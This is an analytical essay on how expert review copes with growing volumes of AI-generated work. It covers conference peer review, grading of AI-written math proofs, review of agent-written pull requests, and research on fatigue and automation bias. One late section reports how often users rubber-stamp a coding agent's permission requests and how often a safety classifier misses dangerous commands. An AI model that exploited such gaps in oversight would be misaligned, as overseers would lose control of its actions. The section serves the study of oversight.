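In 2025 the number of reviewers grew faster than the number of papers at all three conferences. ICLR more than doubled its pool while submissions rose by 60 percent. But in 2026 ICLR's submissions rose by 68 percent while its pool grew by only 18 percent. The fact sheet lists 21,674 reviewers, but only 18,054 wrote reviews. ICLR doesn't explain the difference, but the larger figure may include people who signed up and never delivered a review.

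Submissions to ICML doubled to 24,371 in 2026, according to Wikipedia's *International Conference on Machine Learning*. ICML told its area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee the reviews of each paper, to make sure that every submission had four qualified reviewers, which comes to about 97,000 reviews. At ICLR's rate of 4.2 reviews per reviewer, ICML would have needed about 23,000 reviewers, more than twice as many as it had the year before.

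Conferences have kept up with submissions mainly by recruiting authors as reviewers. ICLR requires authors to review according to how many papers they submit. If each paper needs r reviews and brings in q reviewers, each reviewer writes r/q reviews on average, regardless of how many papers arrive. At ICLR in 2026, r was 3.9 and q was 0.92, which gives the 4.2 reviews per reviewer reported above.

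This works only while submissions grow because more people enter the field. When the same people write more papers, each paper brings in fewer reviewers. If AI allowed every author to submit twice as many papers, q would fall to 0.46 and each reviewer would have to write 8.4 reviews.

It also fails when authors aren't qualified to review. In an explanation of its 2027 rules, ICLR estimates that about 20 percent of its 2026 submissions, or about 3,900 papers, had no qualified reviewer among their authors. At 3.9 reviews each, these papers would need about 15,000 reviews, all from people whose own papers also needed reviews. The actual number was lower because ICLR rejected some of the papers before review. About 40 percent of the 3,900 papers had authors who submitted more than one of them, and ICLR has since limited how many papers such authors can submit.

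### What happens to average experience

A pool that grows this quickly must take in many newcomers. Even if all 5,734 of ICLR's 2023 reviewers had returned in 2026, they would have made up only 26 percent of the pool. Some of the others had no doubt reviewed for other conferences, so they weren't all beginners.

ICLR also raised its number of area chairs from 823 to 1,634 in 2026, which cut the load from 14 papers per chair to 12. But about half of the chairs cannot have held the job the year before. The NeurIPS chairs say that in 2025 they had to choose more area chairs from volunteers, and so had more first-timers. They think recruiting on this scale makes decisions noisier. They also say that experienced reviewers can struggle with new topics, because the communities that will produce experts in those topics are still forming.

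Su and Su write in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews* that the pool of high-quality reviewers has grown much more slowly than submissions. This is plausible, but a headcount cannot confirm it. A conference would have to measure how well its reviewers judge papers, for example by giving new and experienced reviewers the same papers and comparing how often each group misses known errors.

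### A measured case in mathematics

First Proof, a project run by four mathematicians, tests AI systems on research problems that people have solved but not published. It provides unusually clear evidence of how much expert time it takes to judge an AI-written proof. The first batch, in February 2026, had no formal grading, and the organizers found some of the AI solutions nearly impossible to vet, according to Harvard FAS. They recruited referees for later batches.

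First Proof (2026) tested five AI systems on ten problems in its third batch. In October, thirty experts met for two days at Carnegie Mellon University to grade the anonymized answers. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that one system, Anthropic's Siege, declined to answer five of the problems, which left at most 45 answers to grade. The grading took 60 expert-days, an average of at least 1.3 per answer.

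The second batch had the same number of experts and a meeting of the same length (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, *First Proof Second Batch*, 2026).

| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 30 | 30 |
| Length of meeting | 2 days | 2 days |
| Answers graded | 39 | up to 45 |
| Expert-days per answer | 1.5 | at least 1.3 |
| Cost of the OpenAI model's answers | $117 | $36 |
| Cost of ProofCouncil's answers | $3,200 | $1,888 |

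ProofCouncil is an academic system in which several AI models work together on a problem. Between the two batches, the cost of the OpenAI model's answers fell by 69 percent, while the expert time per answer fell by about 13 percent.

The organizers did not publish a record of hours, so the expert-days are calculated from the size and length of a meeting. Two or three referees read each answer, which works out to roughly half a day per reading. A referee who read several answers to the same problem had to learn the problem only once, which would not be true of a random set of papers. The problems were also fairly small, with human proofs of at most 12 pages. The calculation leaves out the work of the editors, who turned the reports into verdicts, and of the problems' authors, who helped find the referees.

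The meeting was also far quicker than ordinary refereeing. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* reports that refereeing a mathematical proof usually takes half a year or more. If a reading takes half a day, most of that time must be waiting. Bringing referees together for two days removes the wait but doesn't make them read faster.

### Experts cost more than the answers

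OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra produced its ten answers in the third batch for $36, or $3.60 each. At an illustrative rate of $500 per expert day, grading one answer would cost about $670, or 185 times as much as producing it.

GPT-6 Astra got seven problems right and ProofCouncil nine, and with grading included, each correct answer costs about $950 from either system. Computing accounts for only about $5 of that for GPT-6 Astra and $210 for ProofCouncil. The rest is grading, because experts have to grade the wrong answers too in order to find the right ones. If the experts' daily rate were higher, ProofCouncil would be cheaper. It can therefore make sense to spend fifty times as much on computing if experts then see fewer wrong answers.

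The five systems together gave 23 correct answers, or one for every 2.6 expert-days. The experts spent about half their time on answers that turned out to be wrong.

The referees graded each answer on correctness, clarity of writing and whether it credited earlier work. A Lean proof would not have helped them judge the last two. They found adequate citations in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten answers. Abouzaid and colleagues report that some answers in the second batch cited papers that did not contain the claimed results, and that several followed a mathematician's earlier paper almost line by line without mentioning it. A referee has to know the literature to notice this.

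### Making wrong answers costly

In its third batch, First Proof introduced a penalty for wrong answers so that AI systems would have a reason to submit nothing when they were likely to be wrong. Referees scored correctness from −1 to 1, and an answer counted as correct at 0.5 or above. A system that declined to answer got 0.

In the simplest version of this rule, a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1. If a system has probability p of being right, its expected score is

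p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

This is positive only when p is above one-half, so to maximize its expected score, a system should not answer when p is below one-half. Without the penalty, it should always answer, because even a tiny chance of being right raises the expected score.

A penalty of 1 still encourages a system to send experts an answer only 51 percent likely to be right. If a wrong answer lost k points, the system should answer only when its chance of being right is above k/(k + 1). First Proof would have to set k at 9 to discourage answers less than 90 percent likely to be right. Whether it should do so depends on how much experts' time is worth compared with a correct proof that never gets submitted.

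The rule also works only if a system can identify which of its answers are likely to be wrong. Siege's five refusals saved about seven expert-days, but two of the five answers it submitted still fell short. Humanize, built on the open-weight model Kimi K3, never declined to answer and produced no correct answers, which used about 13 expert-days.

### Finding the right thirty people

Grading OpenAI's 722 manuscripts from October would take about 960 expert-days, at 1.3 expert-days each. That is more than four years of work for one person, or a day for a thousand mathematicians. If OpenAI released as many papers every month, grading them would occupy about 50 people full time, and mathematics as a whole has enough people for that.

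Matching reviewers to the papers is harder. For the second batch, the people who wrote the ten problems suggested specialists, and First Proof needed several rounds of invitations to get three reviewers for each problem. OpenAI's papers span many disciplines, and only some specialists in each can judge a given result.

Even fewer people are qualified to judge formal statements, because doing so also requires knowing Lean. First Proof's referees did not need that knowledge. Mathlib's volunteer maintainers face a related demand on their time, because they must approve each new definition before it enters the library.

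Many qualified people also decline to review. For its 2026 workshops, NeurIPS (2026) invited 1,021 people to judge proposals, most of them from lists of top reviewers in earlier years, and recruited 353. There were 454 valid proposals, each needing at least two reviewers, so those who accepted had an average of at least 2.6 proposals each. If everyone had accepted, that minimum would have been 0.9.

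Others agree to review and then don't do the work. He and colleagues cite a NeurIPS report that about 35 percent of reviewers for the position paper track were unresponsive the year before. If the other 65 percent had taken over all of their reviews, each would have had 54 percent more work. Careful reviewers are the natural people to ask for help in an emergency, so a shortage can add the most work for the best reviewers.

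### How long a reviewer takes to train

Submissions to ICLR quadrupled between 2023 and 2026, which is less time than the four to six years a doctorate usually takes. A conference can add reviewers to its list in a day, but ICLR says that researchers at the very beginning of their careers may not yet be able to spot common mistakes in experimental design or judge whether a finding is new and significant.

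A simple model shows why fast growth makes a pool less experienced. Suppose it takes five years to become a good reviewer, nobody leaves, and the pool grows by a fraction g every year. The share of people with at least five years' experience is then

1/(1 + g)⁵

When the pool grows by 5 percent a year, 78 percent of reviewers have that much experience, but only 13 percent do when it grows by 50 percent a year, as NeurIPS's did in 2025. New reviewers may be as able as earlier ones were at the same stage, but they have too few experienced colleagues to correct their mistakes. If growth slowed, the share of experienced reviewers would recover within a few years.

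Conferences have tried to train reviewers faster. ICLR began a mentoring scheme for inexperienced reviewers in 2022, and in 2025 it used an AI system to tell reviewers when their comments were vague. This help can teach people to write useful reviews, but it is unlikely to replace years of research in a subject.

First Proof's records could be good teaching material. It publishes the problems, the AI answers and the referees' reports, so a student could grade an answer and then read what two or three experts thought of it. This would be particularly useful for learning to review AI-written proofs. The second batch's referees often found that the answers were meticulous on routine parts but skipped over the hardest steps, so a student could learn to check the hardest steps first.

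### Whether AI takes away the practice

Catalini and colleagues worry that AI will do the routine work through which people become experts, and the second batch of problems gives that worry some support. One problem came from Richard Schwartz, a mathematician at Brown University who had recently settled an old conjecture about how short a paper Möbius band can be. Schwartz asked for a proof of a variant, and he expected a good graduate student who knew the original proof to find one fairly quickly. Three of the four AI systems found a proof, all by adapting Schwartz's earlier argument.

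Another problem, about an equation with random noise, had taken its three authors four to five weeks. One AI system solved it by a different method that impressed the referees.

Students learn a lot from problems like Schwartz's, but a supervisor who wants the result can now get it from an AI system for a few dollars. These results show that AI can do the work, but not that supervisors have stopped giving it to students. Universities can keep setting problems that AI can solve, just as schools still teach arithmetic. The risk of losing this practice is greater in companies, where managers pay junior staff for their output and have less reason to pay them to practice.

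He and colleagues propose that AI do the routine checks on every paper and that people handle mainly the uncertain or disputed cases. This would save experts' time, but newcomers would see fewer of the straightforward papers they usually learn on.

### What pay and better tools could add

Paying reviewers should bring in some of the people who now refuse. First Proof gave its referees modest research funding and found thirty for each batch, even though one of the organizers, Lauren Williams of Harvard, called the grading "kind of a painful, thankless task" in Scientific American. If payment had persuaded half of the 668 people whom NeurIPS invited but did not recruit for its workshops, the number of reviewers would have nearly doubled. But thirty people is a small sample, First Proof found them in a year when it was new and prominent, and a conference needs thousands.

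Paying for every review at a large conference would be expensive but possible. At three hours per review and $100 an hour, ICLR's 76,139 reviews in 2026 would have cost about $23 million, or $1,170 per submission. In *The AI Conference Peer Review Crisis Demands Author Feedback and Reviewer Rewards*, Kim, Lee and Lee suggest cheaper rewards, such as digital badges and scores for a reviewer's impact, and letting authors rate the reviews they receive. Both kinds of reward can persuade experts to review more, but neither creates new experts quickly. If every conference paid, the conferences would partly be bidding for the same people.

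Tools could help by reducing the time each review takes. If ICLR's submissions kept growing by 68 percent a year, a tool that halved that time would offset about 16 months of growth. Some tools also add work. ICLR used software to search submissions for references to papers that do not exist, but the software raised so many false alarms that at least three people had to look at every paper it flagged.

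If pay doubled the hours reviewers were willing to give and tools halved the time each review took, capacity would quadruple. If submissions kept growing by 68 percent a year and the reviewer pool by 18 percent, as at ICLR in 2026, that gain would last about four years. One year's growth is a poor basis for a forecast, and the 2025 figures would give a much more hopeful answer. But training a researcher also takes roughly four years, so at the 2026 rates, pay and tools could cover the gap only if universities began training many more people now.

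## What AI-written code has done to code review

Software developers already handle far more AI-written work than mathematicians or conference referees do, and much of it is public. On GitHub, a website for storing code and proposing changes to it, AI coding agents now take a task, write the code and open the pull request themselves. The reviewer usually gets a description, the code and a set of test results, but rarely a formal specification or a proof.

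### What tests leave to the reviewer

Suppose a shop asks an agent to make its website retry failed card payments. The agent writes code that tries up to three more times, and every test passes. The reviewer still has to find out whether the shop wanted to retry payments that the bank refused, or only those that failed because of a network fault. The code base may already contain a retry function that the agent should have used. The new code could also charge customers twice if the first payment went through and only the confirmation got lost. Tests could check for this, but somebody would have to think of it first.

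Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark around judgments like these. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version as a test of whether a project's maintainer, the person responsible for its code, would merge an AI system's change. *FrontierCode 2.0* (Cognition, 2026), released in October, has larger tasks and stricter standards. More than 20 open-source developers wrote the tasks, using projects they maintain. The grading combines hidden tests with a maintainer's list of criteria. In the previous version, those criteria covered style, project conventions and whether the change broke anything that used to work, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

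Some of the criteria are blocking, so a solution that fails one scores 0 however good the rest is. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score at the release, 45.5 percent, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8 percent and Grok 4.7 with 28.6 percent. In November, Anthropic reported 49.1 percent for Claude Fable 5.2.

These scores are averages, not the share of changes a maintainer would merge. Since no solution can score above 100 percent, a model that averages 45.5 percent must have met the blocking criteria in at least 45.5 percent of its attempts. The criteria also cover correctness, so the scores do not isolate code that works but is unacceptable for other reasons.

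FrontierCode's tasks show how an agent can write code that passes a test but falls short of what a maintainer wants. Many coding benchmarks spell out everything the model must do, but FrontierCode leaves some requirements for the model to infer. For example, a request might describe a bug in one part of a program when the same bug exists in a parallel part. An agent that fixes only the part described has done what the request literally said, and its code would pass a test of that part, but a maintainer would want both fixed.

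Each FrontierCode task took its developer more than 40 hours. Some of that time went into building the task, but no team could spend close to a week writing down what it wants from every change. FrontierCode's standard is also higher than ordinary review's. In 80 percent of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, and Cognition's checks often found unusual cases that the original code handled badly. A model can therefore fail with code that a busy maintainer would have accepted.

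### How often people review agents' changes

The best evidence of what maintainers do in practice comes from AIDev, a public collection of agent-written pull requests. *VeeReview* (2026) puts its size at 932,791 pull requests from 116,211 projects. Most studies use only its more popular projects. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) reports that in projects with at least 500 stars (GitHub users' marks of interest), maintainers merged 6,774, or 61 percent, of the 11,048 agent-written pull requests they had decided on. The rate depends heavily on the agent. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) estimates it at 84 percent for Claude and 43 percent for Devin.

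A rejection does not always mean a reviewer found something wrong. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) cites a study in which only 35.7 percent of rejections reflected a clear failure by the agent. Other common reasons, summarized in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), are that someone had already made the same change or that the reviewers abandoned the pull request.

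In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of human review in AIDev projects with at least 100 stars. They also compared agent-written and human-written changes within the projects that had both. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

| Recorded review | Agent-written, all projects | Agent-written, shared projects | Human-written, shared projects |
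|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| AI only | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| People and AI | 12.0% | 24.4% | 14.3% |
| People only | 3.9% | 5.7% | 16.5% |

In the shared projects, people took a visible part in reviewing 30 percent of the agent-written changes and 31 percent of the human-written ones. The overall figure for agent-written changes, in the first column, is only 16 percent because in the remaining projects 74 percent of them have no recorded review. The projects that use agents most freely may simply be ones that review little.

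These records are a poor guide to how carefully anyone read the code. A maintainer can study a change and merge it without commenting, and a one-word "thanks" counts as human participation. In the shared projects, 26 percent of people's comments on agent-written changes were instructions to an AI agent, compared with 2 percent on human-written changes.

In a different collection of projects, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that more than half of merged agent-written changes in mid-2025 had no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14 percent, roughly the same as for human-written changes. How encouraging this is depends on who counts as a reviewer. For 40.1 percent of agent-written changes, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had set the agent to work. The corresponding figure for human-written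 changes was 21.5 percent. Agent-written changes therefore get less independent review than human-written ones if that developer counts as an author checking their own work, but more if the developer counts as an independent reviewer. The developer knows best what the request meant but is least likely to notice that the request itself was a mistake.

When people review AI-written code, it takes somewhat more effort. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code needed 11.8 percent more rounds of human review. Because the increase per change is small, a much larger review load would have to come mainly from the number of changes.

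### Delays inside companies

Public projects depend heavily on volunteers, so companies may have a different experience. In *When Review Alone No Longer Scales*, Stolze and Strässle (2026) surveyed 50 software practitioners from a Swiss alumni network and interviewed five of them, including one co-author. An engineering manager said the bottleneck was "clearly moving to review." A software architect estimated that reviewing an AI-written implementation by hand took three to four times as long as generating it. This estimate compares review time with generation time, so it doesn't show whether review takes longer than it did before AI.

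The manager also described a project in which AI-written changes piled up for months without enough review. The team noticed the design problems so late that it had to discard and rebuild a substantial feature. The interviews give examples of how review might fail, but five are too few to estimate how often it does.

The largest figures come from companies that sell tools for managing software teams. LinearB's *2026 Software Engineering Benchmarks Report* (2026) covers 8.1 million pull requests from about 4,800 teams. It gives figures for the 75th percentile, which a quarter of pull requests exceed.

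| | Agent-written | Written with AI help | Written without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | 293 | 408 | 157 |
| Minutes before review starts | 1,055 | 496 | 201 |
| Minutes from then until merging | 382 | 194 | 252 |

Changes written by AI agents waited nearly 18 hours for a reviewer, about five times as long as changes written without AI, which waited just over three hours. Teams merged 32.7 percent of the agents' changes within 30 days, compared with 84.4 percent of those written without AI. Faros, another vendor, has reported that AI use is correlated with more merged changes and longer reviews.

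### What else could explain the delays

Agents' changes wait five times as long as human-written ones, which suggests that reviewers put agents' changes aside and deal with their colleagues' work first. Pearson, in *Code generation is faster than ever, but shipping value isn't*, a post on LinearB's website, attributes the long waits to reviewers who are already overwhelmed. The data cannot establish this, because if a team simply had too few reviewers and took changes in order of arrival, human-written changes would wait just as long as agents' changes.

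LinearB's own report offers reasons why they might, though it warns that correlation is not causation. Many agent-written changes have no human owner pressing for a decision, and teams often give agents minor tasks that nobody is in a hurry to finish. The changes are also larger, but size cannot be the whole explanation. Changes written with AI help are the largest of all, yet they went from the start of review to merging faster than any others. Their reviewers may have skimmed them, or a developer who could answer questions may have sped up the review.

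Comparing changes across projects can give the opposite result from comparing them within a project. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) examined changes to the files that set up servers and networks. Projects merged 87.4 percent of the changes from agents whose involvement nobody had disclosed, and 78.9 percent of those from people. Adjusting for size, month and the tool involved reduced the agents' lead from 8.5 percentage points to 6.2. When changes were compared within the same project, the agents' merge rate was 4 points lower than people's.

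Agents can have a higher overall merge rate than people even if they do worse in every project. Suppose a lenient project merges 95 percent of people's changes and 92 percent of agents', while a strict project merges 60 percent and 55 percent. If 90 percent of the agents' changes go to the lenient project and people's changes are split evenly, the overall rates are 88 percent for agents and 78 percent for people.

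The same problem affects a comparison in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026). Projects merged 45 percent of the agent-written changes that only AI had reviewed and 68 percent of those that only people had reviewed. AI reviews may have been less useful, but people may also have chosen to review the changes they already wanted.

A better test of whether reviewers are the limit would be to measure how long human-written changes wait for review after a team starts using agents. If those waits grew while the team's size, its reviewing hours and the length of its human-written changes stayed the same, competition for reviewers would be a likely cause. Introducing agents at different times across similar teams would strengthen the evidence. Faros found more merges and longer reviews, which fits a growing workload but also shows that review had not stopped output from rising. The teams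 must have spent more time on review, read less carefully, or already had some spare capacity.

### Smaller changes, routing and specifications

Teams can try to reduce the work of review before settling the cause. Some projects have introduced rules on disclosure and accountability for AI-written contributions (*Plausible Is Not Enough*, 2026). Others change what reviewers have to read.

The simplest step is to ask agents for smaller changes. A reviewer can understand 100 lines more easily than 400, and can reject one part without holding up the others. But four 100-line changes contain as much code as one 400-line change, and each has to wait for a reviewer. If each part waited 1,055 minutes, and its wait began only after the team merged the previous part, the waits alone would total almost three days. Small changes save more time when the agent also writes less code overall.

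Routing changes by risk sends only some of them to human reviewers. Pearson proposes fast-tracking documentation and routine updates to outside software packages, while keeping human reviewers for sensitive code such as login controls. According to Pearson, the restaurant company Yum! Brands automated 35.8 percent of its pull requests with LinearB's tools and saved 321 developer hours a month, about the working time of two people. In writing analyzed by Agarwal and colleagues, practitioners also expected risk-based rules to shorten waits, and rules requiring human approval of every change to lengthen them.

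Risky changes are hard to recognize before they cause trouble. In the SSH program described earlier, swapping two values was enough to break the encrypted connection. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues compared agent-written changes that later needed a fix with those that didn't, and found almost no difference in the signals visible when the team merged them. The exception was the number of commits, or saved steps, that a change took. Within a given project, a change with ten times as many commits had about six times the odds of needing a fix. Teams could consider the number of commits along with the subject of the change, so that a struggling agent's work goes to a person even when the files look harmless.

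A more ambitious approach is to review the specification instead of the code, as Hickey's plan would do with formal proofs. Most teams would use something less demanding, such as examples of correct behavior that software can run as tests. Zietsman (2026) describes a program that calculates how much reserve fuel an aircraft must carry. The rule is 30 minutes for jets and 45 for piston-engined aircraft, but the program swaps the two. Nothing in the code looks suspicious. An example stating that a jet needs 30 minutes would expose the error, and an aviation expert could check that example without knowing how to program.

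Zietsman's examples caught every error in a set of small experiments, but Zietsman knew where the errors were. In real projects, people would have to think of the right examples in advance. An architect in Stolze and Strässle's study estimated that refining specifications took two-thirds of the time in AI-assisted work, so this approach may move expert effort to an earlier stage without reducing it much. Another participant turned every important rule that kept coming up in review into an automatic check, so that reviewers don't have to repeat the same comment. Some decisions about design and long-term maintenance depended too much on context to be checked this way.

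### Whether low-risk changes need a human reader

The argument for merging some changes unread is that reviewers could put their time to better use. One of Stolze and Strässle's participants would accept a short-lived prototype that no developer understood, but wanted somebody to understand every statement in a database migration, which moves or restructures a company's stored data. If a mistake in the prototype is easy to spot and undo, fixing it later may take less time than looking for it beforehand.

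This can be written as a rule. Let p be the chance that a change contains a defect that will need fixing, q the chance that a reviewer would catch it, L the cost of letting it through and c the cost of the review. Reading the change is worthwhile when

p × q × L > c

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues give a rough value for p. They looked for later pull requests that corrected a merged change, and had people and an AI model verify the matches. Within 30 days, 3.7 percent of agent-written changes needed a fix, compared with 2.3 percent of human-written ones. Within the same projects, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agent-written changes, with a margin of error from 1.10 to 2.39.

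If 3.7 percent of changes contain a defect, a review takes 20 minutes and a reviewer catches half of all defects, review saves more time than it takes only when the average defect would cause more than 18 hours of work. A spelling mistake in the documentation causes far less work than that, but a flaw in the login system could cause far more. Agents also reduce the work that many defects cause, since the same agent that wrote the change supplied about 70 percent of the fixes.

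The true value of p for unread changes could be higher, because human review had already removed other defects from some of the changes in the study. Counting fixes also misses defects that nobody has noticed, which are probably more common in code that nobody reads. For current agents, the value could be lower, since the data come from the first half of 2025.

Whether maintainers merged a change is not enough to answer the question either. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a study of 1,210 merged bug fixes in which merging was a poor indicator of the code's later quality. A company could get better evidence by randomly choosing which of its low-risk changes people read, then recording every fix, reversal and failure over the next several months and the hours each one took. It would need about 3,800 changes in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the defect rate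 from 2 to 3 percent. A large company could collect that many fairly quickly.

The company should also ask developers from both groups to modify the code later. Reviewers learn how a program works by reading it, so a team that stops reading the code may find it harder to change. Stolze and Strässle cite an experiment with 151 professional developers that found no significant difference between how easily other people could maintain code written with AI help and code written without it. But those developers had worked on the code themselves, so the result may not extend to code that no person has read.

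Rare disasters are harder to rule out. If none of the 3,800 unread changes caused a serious failure, the true rate could still be as high as one in about 1,270. At that rate, a company that merges 10,000 such changes a year would have almost eight serious failures. A good record is therefore not enough to call a type of change low-risk. The company also has to limit the damage a bad change could do, for example by keeping unread code away from payments and customer data and making sure it can quickly restore the previous version.

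## How fatigue and routine approval weaken review

Asking a person to approve every change helps only if that person is still looking carefully. Approving a change without careful review is rubber-stamping. Laziness is one cause, but psychologists have found that conscientious people also miss things when they watch for too long, when what they are looking for is rare, and when a machine has already given an answer. Most of the experiments used dials, X-ray images or letters on a screen, so applying their results to proofs and code takes some extrapolation.

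### Long watches

During the Second World War, British airborne radar operators missed more and more submarines as their watches went on, although they were well trained and motivated. After the Royal Air Force asked for help, the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the problem in the laboratory. In his best-known test, people watched a pointer move around a clock face in equal steps and reported the occasional double step. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from a National Research Council report, says that detection fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session. In many later experiments, the decline was complete within 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

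Reviewing a pull request is different from watching a radar screen because code doesn't vanish the way a radar blip does. Experiments with complicated displays have also given mixed results. When people monitored between 6 and 36 sources at once, their detection rate barely fell over several hours, though they missed signals throughout. In another experiment, with three displays, the decline began at the first signal. Long sessions probably make reviewers less careful, but Mackworth's half-hour figure is a poor guide to when this begins.

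### Rare targets

In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30 percent when only 1 percent of the pictures did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025). The paper lists similar results for driving hazards, skin lesions and mammograms.

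Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, describes an experiment that slipped 100 old cases into a hospital's normal breast screening over many months, so that cancers remained about as rare as usual. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers in those cases. When they read the same cases as a separate set, in which half showed cancer, they missed only 12 percent, as *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports.

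Detection can fall much further for the rarest targets. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analyzed millions of luggage searches by players of a mobile game. Players spotted 92 percent of the illegal items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

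A person may miss a target because they can't tell it from its surroundings, or because they notice something odd but want more evidence before reporting it. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to separate these causes. Rarity made people much more reluctant to report a target, by 1.8 standard deviations on average, but had no clear effect on their ability to tell targets from other things. The true increase in reluctance may be smaller, because small studies reported the largest effects, a common sign that studies with weak results went unpublished.

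People miss some targets because they answer too quickly. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that people respond faster when targets are rare, and that they often catch their own mistakes if they can change their answer. Review software could easily allow this, but Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, found that it did not help in harder searches, and judging a specification is closer to a hard search.

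### Trust in the machine's answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and search less for evidence against it. In a 1999 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students ran a simplified flight simulator with gauges that were always accurate. Some also had a computer that announced important events and recommended actions. When the computer failed to announce an event, these students responded 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for the same events among students without the computer. When it recommended a wrong action, students followed it about 65 percent of the time, although the gauges contradicted it.

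Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments and found that people neglect to monitor automation mainly when other tasks compete for their attention, as they do for most reviewers. Experts showed the same bias as beginners, and neither training nor instructions prevented it.

A 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues suggests that expertise helps reviewers somewhat in resisting wrong suggestions. They gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists chose the right rating 82 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 46 percent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80 and 20 percent.

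For code and proofs, the danger is that reviewers will take a machine's approval to cover more than it does. A reviewer who sees the label "checked in Lean" may read the statement less skeptically, even though the check does not cover whether the statement expresses the intended claim. Unlike the flight computer's output, the kernel's result is correct in this case, but the reviewer mistakes it for evidence that the statement is right too.

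### Why better filters can make the remaining defects harder to notice

When software removes most defects before review, reviewers encounter them less often. Suppose reviewers receive 1,000 code changes, of which 40 contain ordinary bugs and 10 do something the customer never wanted. Without the software, reviewers catch 80 percent of each kind, so eight bugs and two unwanted changes get through.

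Now suppose automatic checks find all 40 bugs and the authors fix them. Just 1 percent of the changes still have a defect, and only people can catch these defects. If reviewers become less alert and miss half of them, five unwanted changes get through. Total missed defects fall from ten to five, so the checks are clearly worth having, but the number of unwanted changes that get through rises from two to five.

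The 50 percent figure is an assumption, and the effect might not occur. Chen and Howe describe experiments in which people who were looking for any tool noticed a rare tool more often if another kind of tool appeared frequently. But a water bottle that appeared in 44 percent of pictures did not help people notice a gun that appeared in 1 percent. Removing ordinary bugs might therefore make reviewers less alert to unwanted behavior if they look for "anything wrong." If they think of bugs and unwanted behavior as different targets, finding bugs may never have kept them alert to unwanted behavior, and removing the bugs would do no harm.

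A filter that removes good items makes defects more common among the items left to review. If software could safely approve 900 of the 1,000 changes and leave all ten bad ones among the other 100, one change in ten would have a defect instead of one in a hundred, and reviewers would have a tenth as much to read. The risk is that the software approves some bad changes, which nobody then sees. If it approved two of the ten and reviewers caught 80 percent of the other eight, they would catch 6.4 on average, more than the five they would catch by reading everything at a 50 percent catch rate.

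### How often people approve an AI agent's requests

Coding agents provide the most direct evidence of routine approval. Anthropic's Claude Code used to ask for permission by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of these requests. An earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave 93 percent and described users who gradually stop paying attention to what they approve. Many users avoid the requests altogether by turning off permission checks, as happens at the start of a quarter of interactive sessions.

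Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. If one request in 200 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5 percent. Users also reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. But a plan gives them more to disagree with than a command does, and they can reject one because they prefer another approach.

To find out what users miss, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

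Fatigue seems to contribute to the decline, but it explains only a small part of the problem, since even fresh testers approved five out of six dangerous commands. Some of the decline might come from differences between testers, if those who reached 50 requests were the ones who clicked fastest. The testers were not protecting their own files, so they had less reason to be careful than ordinary users. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was about to replace these requests with an automatic classifier as the default.

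The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. People refused only six of the 116 it missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. If people's refusals had been independent of the classifier's, they would have included about 16 of the 116. So the commands the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people as well, although the numbers are small. Anthropic acknowledges that someone who carefully checks every action may do better than its classifier, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to infrastructure.

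### How fast people can read code

The best-known figures on review speed come from a study at Cisco Systems, which SmartBear published in 2006 in Jason Cohen's *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review*. The study covered 2,500 reviews of 3.2 million lines of code by about 50 developers over ten months. When reviewers read faster than about 450 lines an hour, they found fewer defects per line than average in 87 percent of cases. SmartBear recommended reviewing no more than 400 lines at a time and stopping after 60 to 90 minutes.

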